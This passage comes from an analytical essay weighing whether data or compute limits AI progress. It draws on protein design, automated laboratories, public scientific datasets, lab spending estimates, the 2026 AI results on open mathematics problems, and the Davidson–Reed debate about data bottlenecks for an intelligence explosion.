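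GPT-6 is also still worse than specialised models at predicting a protein's complete structure from its sequence. This is roughly what we would expect if models learn the principles of protein chemistry from text better than they learn the positions of thousands of atoms, though the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

Connecting a general model to a specialised one may be more practical than teaching the general model everything. In *Calpha*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Qwen to call SimpleFold, an existing structure predictor, whenever a question needs a protein structure. The extra training lowered the model's accuracy on 350 general questions from 77.4% to 70.3%, or about 25 more wrong answers.

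Anthropic also combined general models with specialised tools. pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* reports that two Claude models produced binders for 14 of 15 targets, with success rates of 26.7% and 22.6%. These results suggest that a general model can make good use of what specialised models learned from measurements, without having to learn it all itself. The success rates are higher than GPT-6.2's, but the targets and tools were different, so they don't show that Claude understands proteins better.

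### Automated laboratories

These experiments also produce new data. Adaptyv, the company whose automated laboratory tested Claude's designs, says it released the sequences and results on Proteinbase, an open platform. The release covers 1,320 designs with reliable measurements. Most of them didn't bind, so it includes many negative results, which papers tend to omit.

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks went further and let a model choose the experiments. They connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to find a cheaper way to make a protein using the machinery of cells but no living cells. The model proposed mixtures of ingredients, the laboratory tested them, and the model used the results to choose the next ones. According to Scientific American, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures in two months and cut the cost of the protein by about 40% compared with an earlier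 benchmark from Stanford.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) draws the same contrast with mathematics, where people can often evaluate an idea without physical work. Automation speeds up laboratory testing, but it remains much slower than checking answers in mathematics. The laboratory ran about 600 tests a day. Reinforcement learning on 10,000 mathematics problems can easily involve 1.6 million attempts, and the same number of laboratory tests would take more than seven years at that rate.

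If each result takes 100 tokens to record, 36,000 results come to only 3.6 million tokens, about as much text as 216 arXiv papers. They are valuable because they cover one question densely, include the failures, and come from tests that were all done the same way. But they would probably teach a model little about a different protein, and even less about cancer.

An automated laboratory can also make consistent errors. If a machine always dispenses slightly too little of one ingredient, thousands of results will agree with one another, and a model trained on them will learn the error. A second laboratory still has to repeat at least some of the tests, so automation doesn't eliminate the cost of replication.

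### Public datasets and simulation

Governments have begun to pay for data specifically for training AI. In June 2025 the British government announced up to £8 million for OpenBind, a project to measure how drug-like molecules attach to proteins. It aims to produce 500,000 structures, several times as many as AlphaFold was trained on. Each should cost far less than $100,000, because a laboratory can crystallise one protein many times and add a different molecule each time. Reusing proteins this way also means that the dataset will cover fewer kinds of protein than one would expect from 500,000 structures.

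The United States has put more emphasis on data that already exist. President Trump's November 2025 order launching the Genesis Mission directs the Department of Energy to build a platform where researchers can train models on federal scientific datasets. The order also covers robotic laboratories. In fields where government archives hold unused measurements, opening the archives could be quicker than repeating the experiments.

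Simulation can produce data without laboratory experiments. In May 2025 Meta and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory released Open Molecules 2025, a collection of more than 100 million calculations of the energy of molecules and the forces on their atoms. The calculations took about 6 billion processor-hours, roughly 60 each. A model trained on the results can estimate the same quantities much faster, so chemists can study larger systems or longer reactions.

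The calculations use an approximation to quantum mechanics, and a model trained on them learns the approximation's errors. For many small molecules, the approximation is accurate enough to be useful, and chemists can check a sample of the results against measurements. In this part of chemistry, a developer can use computing power to generate training data, much as AlphaProof did with formal proofs.

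Nobody can simulate a tumour in a mouse with comparable accuracy, because no known equations describe its cells, blood supply and immune system in enough detail. The experiments are also slow because tumours take weeks to grow. Errington and colleagues worked from 2013 to 2020 to complete their 50 experiments.

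## Whether data or compute limits progress

The binding constraint on progress is the input on which extra spending would help most. Much of laboratory science is clearly short of measurements, because computing power cannot shorten the weeks a tumour takes to grow. Mathematics is harder to judge, because a developer can spend on more data or more compute, and both usually help.

### A test for the binding constraint

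The direct test is to increase data while holding compute fixed, then increase compute while holding data fixed. The comparison is fair only if the two increases cost the same.

Lovelace and colleagues fitted a scaling law to web text. Under that law, for a model with 250 million parameters and 5 billion training tokens, doubling the parameters would lower the loss by 0.12 nats and doubling the text would lower it by 0.09. Either change doubles the training compute, so enlarging the model is the better use of compute even if the extra text is free.

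If the model already has 2.5 billion parameters, however, doubling them would lower the loss by only 0.06 nats, while doubling the text would still lower it by 0.09. Gaining 0.09 nats from size alone would require almost tripling the model, which takes about twice as much extra compute as doubling the text. More text is therefore the better purchase, as long as it costs less than the original training run.

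Compute can also produce training data, as it did for AlphaProof, so the two limits are not fully separate. Where compute can make good data at a reasonable price, spending more on compute can fix a shortage of data.

Whether data or compute is the limit also depends on the stage. In pretraining, the question is whether more text would help more than a larger model. In reinforcement learning, a developer can run out of problems of suitable difficulty, and the model then learns nothing from extra compute. When a trained model is answering questions, its training data are fixed and only compute can increase. Giving AlphaProof 360 times as much search raised its score on past Olympiad problems by about ten points.

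Whether data or compute limits progress also depends on the field, because researchers can use compute to check a model's proofs, but mostly not to determine whether the cancer drugs it proposes would work.

### Reasoning training after 2025

In 2025 Epoch AI examined how long the compute used for reasoning training could keep growing. OpenAI had trained o3 only four months after o1, with ten times as much of this compute. OpenAI published no absolute figures, so Epoch AI looked at DeepSeek-R1, which scored similarly to o1. R1's reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10²³ operations, cost about $1 million and generated about 2 trillion tokens, 25 times the estimated number in all published mathematics papers.

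The largest training runs have already used more than 10²⁶ operations. If o1's reasoning training needed about as much compute as R1's, then o3's needed about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, or a seventeenth of 10²⁶. If reasoning training grew tenfold every four months, it would catch up with the largest runs in about half a year, even if those runs also grew fourfold a year. Epoch AI allowed up to a year or so for it to catch up. After that, reasoning training could grow only as fast as total compute, and progress might slow.

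The same analysis includes an example of data replacing compute. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning went through only 90 updates of reinforcement learning, each with 8 attempts at each of 64 problems. Assuming 10,000 tokens per attempt, which is a guess, this comes to about 460 million tokens and 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly a fifteen-thousandth of R1's total. The model still scored well because it had first learned from the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini. OpenAI had already paid for the compute behind that reasoning, so the saving was available only to a developer that could learn from a stronger developer's model.

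Compute has since grown at close to the expected rate. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power grew around fourfold in 2025, allowing for better chips. It also reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while chip capacity grew only 2.6-fold, so spending alone understates how much more work models can do.

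Progress in mathematics did not slow as Epoch AI had thought it might. This doesn't prove that compute mattered less than expected, since nobody outside the companies knows how much of it went to reasoning training. But Epoch AI had also suggested that better data and methods might have produced most of the gains so far, in which case slower growth in compute would matter less.

GPT-5 is some evidence for that possibility. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for that of GPT-4.5, an earlier and weaker model. OpenAI could have scaled post-training further, but this would have taken more time and compute, and competitors were close. Epoch AI expected larger runs to return once OpenAI had worked out how to scale post-training productively. If Epoch AI is right, part of the constraint in 2025 was not knowing what to train on.

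Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on its general index of capabilities and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering, Astra scored 164 and Fable scored 167. Total compute can't explain why each model leads on a different measure, so the choice of training data and tasks probably explains part of the difference.

The 2025 analysis also warned that developers might run out of suitable problems. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish how many they use, but if there was a shortage, it evidently did not stop models from improving at mathematics.

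### What laboratories spend

Final training runs take a small part of research spending. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, with only about 10% going to the final runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other work. Final runs were also a minority of research compute at MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending before going public.

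Breakdowns for other companies are less detailed. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's total spending in 2025 at about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion on training models. The training figure doesn't separate final runs from experiments.

Spending on data is even less certain. The news site Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside suppliers and tens of billions on compute. It also cites guesses that about 20% of compute goes to generating data. If that share held for the $5 billion OpenAI spent on compute in 2024, the company would have spent $1 billion generating data, twice as much as it spent on final training runs.

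These totals don't show that compute is the scarcer input. A company that spends well moves money between inputs until an extra dollar would help equally wherever it was spent, so a large total for compute could just mean that a lot of it is useful. Spending on data could also be low because there is no more of the right kind to buy. The rapid growth in data purchases over two years is better evidence, and suggests that companies found the extra data worth having.

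MiniMax and Z.ai could copy many methods from larger competitors, yet Epoch AI notes that both still spent much more on experiments than on final training runs. Some of those experiments must have compared datasets, so a developer with little compute would also find it harder to choose good data.

### Open problems as evidence

The mathematics results of 2026 show what models could do with existing data and compute. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems were solved in the six months to December. Mathematicians had resolved fewer than that from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for one year was four. AI systems found some of the solutions, and people with heavy AI assistance found others. On 20 November, for example, Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models.

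Published mathematics grows by only 2% or 3% a year, so it had barely changed in the meantime. 2026 was therefore an informal version of the test, with the literature nearly fixed and everything else increasing. Results still jumped, so a shortage of published papers can't have been what limited progress on these problems.

However, the count ranks problems by how often papers mention them, so all 100 have an unusually large written record. A model might do much worse on a subject that only a few people have written about.

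OpenAI's results give a rough idea of the compute involved.

| Effort in 2026 | Results | Compute | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten long-standing problems, August | 10 | Not published | $2,000 in total |
| Navier–Stokes, September | 1 | 130 billion output tokens | $6.5 million |
| Release of 722 manuscripts, October | 372 groups of results | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro compute each | $100 to $1,000 each |

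The first cost comes from OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* and covers only the tokens needed to find the solutions. For September, Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) prices at $15 million the 300 billion tokens that OpenAI's agents generated on all the problems they tried. At that rate, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. These estimates use public prices for GPT-6 Astra, not the cost of the unreleased model OpenAI used, but Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives also put the cost in the millions.

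If all of the roughly 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes ran for the full 88 hours, each generated about 41 tokens a second. A single agent at that speed would have needed 100 years to write as much as all of them together, so more compute made the work faster as well as increasing the amount of text.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) also describes a good deal of human direction. Staff gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem, some asking for a proof and others for a disproof. Nearly 100 agents solved a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler solution and passed useful ideas between groups. It also switched to a further-trained version of the model partway through. This much compute was enough,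 but there was no smaller run on the same problem to test whether all of it was necessary.

The October release is a broader test, because OpenAI gave the same model about 4,000 problems. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 63% of the 372 problems, or about 234, as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42%. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14.

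The costs in the table exclude failed attempts. If each of the 4,000 attempts cost $100 to $1,000, the total was $0.4 million to $4 million, or about $2,000 to $17,000 per full solution. At the lower end, a new theorem cost less than the roughly $2,500 the Brazilian replication project spent to repeat one experiment.

A few results needed more compute. For example, the model proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. OpenAI says this proof did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of compute.

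Nobody could have copied these solutions from the literature, because they did not exist. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes an earlier test of the same kind that used ten research problems experts had written and solved privately. Counterexamples, which a computer might find by search, make up only 21% of the October results.

But many of the ingredients had already been published. The paper on the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised a favourite technique, which replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. The technique and two papers that use it appear in OpenAI's solutions to two problems, and Sauer was stunned by how different the problems were.

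These examples support the claim that the literature contains much of the knowledge needed for new mathematics, even if it leaves out how people found it. They don't show how much of the success came from the papers, from the rest of OpenAI's undisclosed training data, from reinforcement learning or from the compute used for solving. OpenAI said it was unlikely, but could not rule out, that de-identified data from Alpöge and Buckmaster's use of its products had helped improve its models.

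Mathematicians have asked for more openness. A week before the October release, an advisory group hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). For each result, the group asks laboratories to publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken, the estimated cost and the number of comparable problems the model failed to solve. OpenAI gave prompts and summaries for only ten results. Full compliance would make the compute side of the test much clearer, but the group does not ask laboratories to disclose training data.

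### What opening the closed literature would add

If every publisher opened its archive, developers could train models on the newly available papers or let models look them up while solving a problem, and these two uses would have quite different benefits.

Training on the archives would take little compute, because they would add at most about 70 billion tokens of mathematics papers to those on arXiv, plus books. One pass over that text with the largest K2-Horizon model would use about 0.5% as much compute as the model's pretraining run.

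Training on the closed text would probably also bring only a small gain, judging by the DeepSeekMath and *Data Darwinism* experiments, though a leading model could benefit more than the small models tested. Leading companies may have already trained on some of this text. A university group that had trained only on open papers would gain more.

Looking a paper up largely avoids the learnability gap. Training on one paper changes billions of parameters slightly, and the model may never be able to recall the theorem. A model that reads the paper while working on a problem has the exact statement and proof in its context. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents could read a stored copy of the internet and run code. *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (Anderson, 2026) advises people working on an open problem to paste in the whole LaTeX source of any relevant arXiv paper.

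Reading papers also takes little compute. Fifty average papers come to about 835,000 tokens, less than the 1 million to 20 million that Leech and colleagues estimate for each October result.

*Lost in the Literature*, an essay on mathematical search, describes a quick experiment in which a language model was asked where to find results drawn at random from random papers. The model never named the right article. This suggests that models need a search engine to find rare results, but it is weak evidence of how much mathematics they remember, because a model can know a theorem without knowing its source.

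Ordinary search engines handle mathematics badly. The statement 1 + 3 + … + (2n − 1) = n² stays the same theorem if n is replaced by another letter, but becomes false if the minus sign becomes a plus. A lemma may also depend on symbols defined twenty pages earlier. The project behind the essay therefore extracts each statement from a paper's LaTeX source and attaches the definitions it needs. It has released 10,000 papers in this form.

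Sometimes a searcher doesn't know what an idea is called. In 2016 the mathematician Terence Tao worked out a way to grade exams in which students say how confident they are in each answer. He suspected the idea was old but could not find it. A reader soon pointed out that statisticians call such methods proper scoring rules. An open archive would not have helped Tao without a way to find the name from a description of the idea.

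Closed papers may matter less than they seem, because a model can often reprove a missing lemma. If the lemma is no harder than a typical problem in the October release, this might cost $100 to $1,000, and opening the paper saves at most that much. Access to a closed proof of several hundred pages would be worth far more. Most of the benefit of opening the archives would then come from a small number of problems, and it could easily fail to show up in an average benchmark score. Access also matters for credit. The advisory group asks laboratories to search the literature for related ideas and cite them, even when a model found the ideas independently, and laboratories can't do this properly for papers they can't read.

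About 3,600 of OpenAI's 4,000 problems produced no published result, and these failures would be a good way to test whether data or compute is the tighter constraint. One could divide a sample of them into four groups and give the model ten times the compute for the first, the relevant closed-access papers for the second, both for the third, and neither for the fourth. If adding the papers led to more solutions per dollar than adding compute, access to the literature would be the tighter constraint. Nobody seems to have run this experiment.

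In the experimental sciences, a model could find more reported conclusions by looking up more papers, but it could not recover a missing measurement by reasoning.

### Data above the human level

Some forecasters expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation speeds up the next. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's forecast on data bottlenecks, argues that data shortages would slow this process but not stop it.

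Davidson responds to worries about data quantity by arguing that the forecasts rest on software progress, which means getting the same ability from less compute and less data. Researchers can also reuse the same data in every experiment, so running more experiments takes more compute but not more text.

Davidson gives more weight to data quality. Developers now use human skill to improve data by filtering good writing from bad, paying experts to demonstrate their work and turning complex software into exercises. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for this purpose. Davidson calls the best data available this way the "human-quality ceiling". To get beyond it, AI systems have to make better examples than any they have seen. A model could spend a long time on each answer, train on the results until it can produce them quickly, and repeat the process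 from its new level.

Making data this way takes more effort, but Davidson argues that the increase is proportionally about the same for each generation. Suppose three successive advances would have taken 12, 8 and 5.3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 12 and 8 months, and progress still accelerates. Davidson would be surprised if data shortages made the whole process take more than twice as long.

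The argument depends on the delay staying constant. If the delay grew so that the three advances took 1, 1.5 and 2.25 times as long as the argument assumes, each would take 12 months and the acceleration would disappear. A constant delay is plausible in mathematics because Lean checks a superhuman proof in the same way as a student's. AlphaProof's progress from training on its own proofs, and the open problems solved since, are good evidence that models can make useful data above the level of existing examples. Davidson's premise is weaker in AI research, where the real test of a new training method may be a large training run, and larger runs cost more.

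Davidson also thinks a lack of compute could stop the explosion, because some software improvements work only in larger models with more training compute. If software progress were half as fast without growth in compute, it might no longer accelerate. Davidson calls this very plausible, but counts it as a shortage of compute. These arguments all concern the period after AI systems can match human AI researchers. Davidson accepts that a lack of data might significantly delay AI systems from reaching that level, since few records show skills such as choosing a promising experiment.

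### Expertise that nobody has recorded

Tom Reed, a former researcher at GovAI, an AI governance institute, thinks the delay would last years. In an interview with Transformer, Reed argued that AI research consists of many skills that people learn from experience, such as coordinating dozens of projects or running huge computing clusters. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads, and some depends on studies that nobody has done, so even a more efficient learner would have no data to learn it from.

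Reed's example is the chip manufacturer TSMC. Even if every employee wore a camera, explained the job aloud and answered the AI's questions, it would take months to collect enough data to begin. The first attempt would probably fail, and researchers would need more time to learn how to use this kind of data.

Davidson's estimate for collecting data is similar. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their work for four months, AI systems would have over 300 years of experience in that job. Davidson and Reed disagree mainly about how many rounds of data collection the systems would need. Davidson expects AI systems by then to learn at least as efficiently as people do, so one round might be enough. Reed expects repeated failures that add up to several years.

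Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, also sees expertise as the main limit. The company builds training environments, which are sets of automatically scored tasks, for leading AI companies. One of its projects trains models to resist hidden instructions from attackers, and it needs specialists in such attacks, who are very scarce. McIntyre says that building environments too quickly produces "slop", and that recordings of experts at work are too unstructured for current methods. McIntyre sells what these experts produce, so has some interest in calling them scarce, but is also in a good position to know whether they are.

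Mathematics is the best available test of whether models need this unrecorded knowledge, and the result counts against Reed. Papers omit most of how mathematicians found their proofs, yet models solved famous problems, probably because they had gained their own experience by practicing on problems whose solutions could be reliably checked.

The same results don't answer all of Reed's case. People chose almost all of the problems, so the results are weak evidence about whether a model can judge which questions are worth asking. Feedback from a chip factory is also slow and expensive. Transformer cites the example of self-driving cars, which learned partly by the same kind of self-play as AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind system that mastered chess in four hours. The cars have taken decades because safety limits how quickly each version can practise on real roads.

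AI research falls between mathematics and chip-making in how quickly ideas can be tested. A model can test a small change to a program within minutes, but it may take months of work on a large model to find out whether a new training method is useful. Reed's argument is therefore most persuasive for the parts of AI research that take a lot of time and compute, and Davidson's for the parts that a model can practise with little of either.

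Evidence on how well learning methods transfer to new tasks could narrow the disagreement before either forecast comes true. Davidson suggests developing a method on coding and mathematics, then testing how quickly it masters unfamiliar tasks such as using specialised accounting software or a government's computer systems. If it succeeded with little human data, Reed's case would be much weaker. If each new system still required thousands of expert demonstrations, the shortage of specialists McIntyre describes would limit the whole field.
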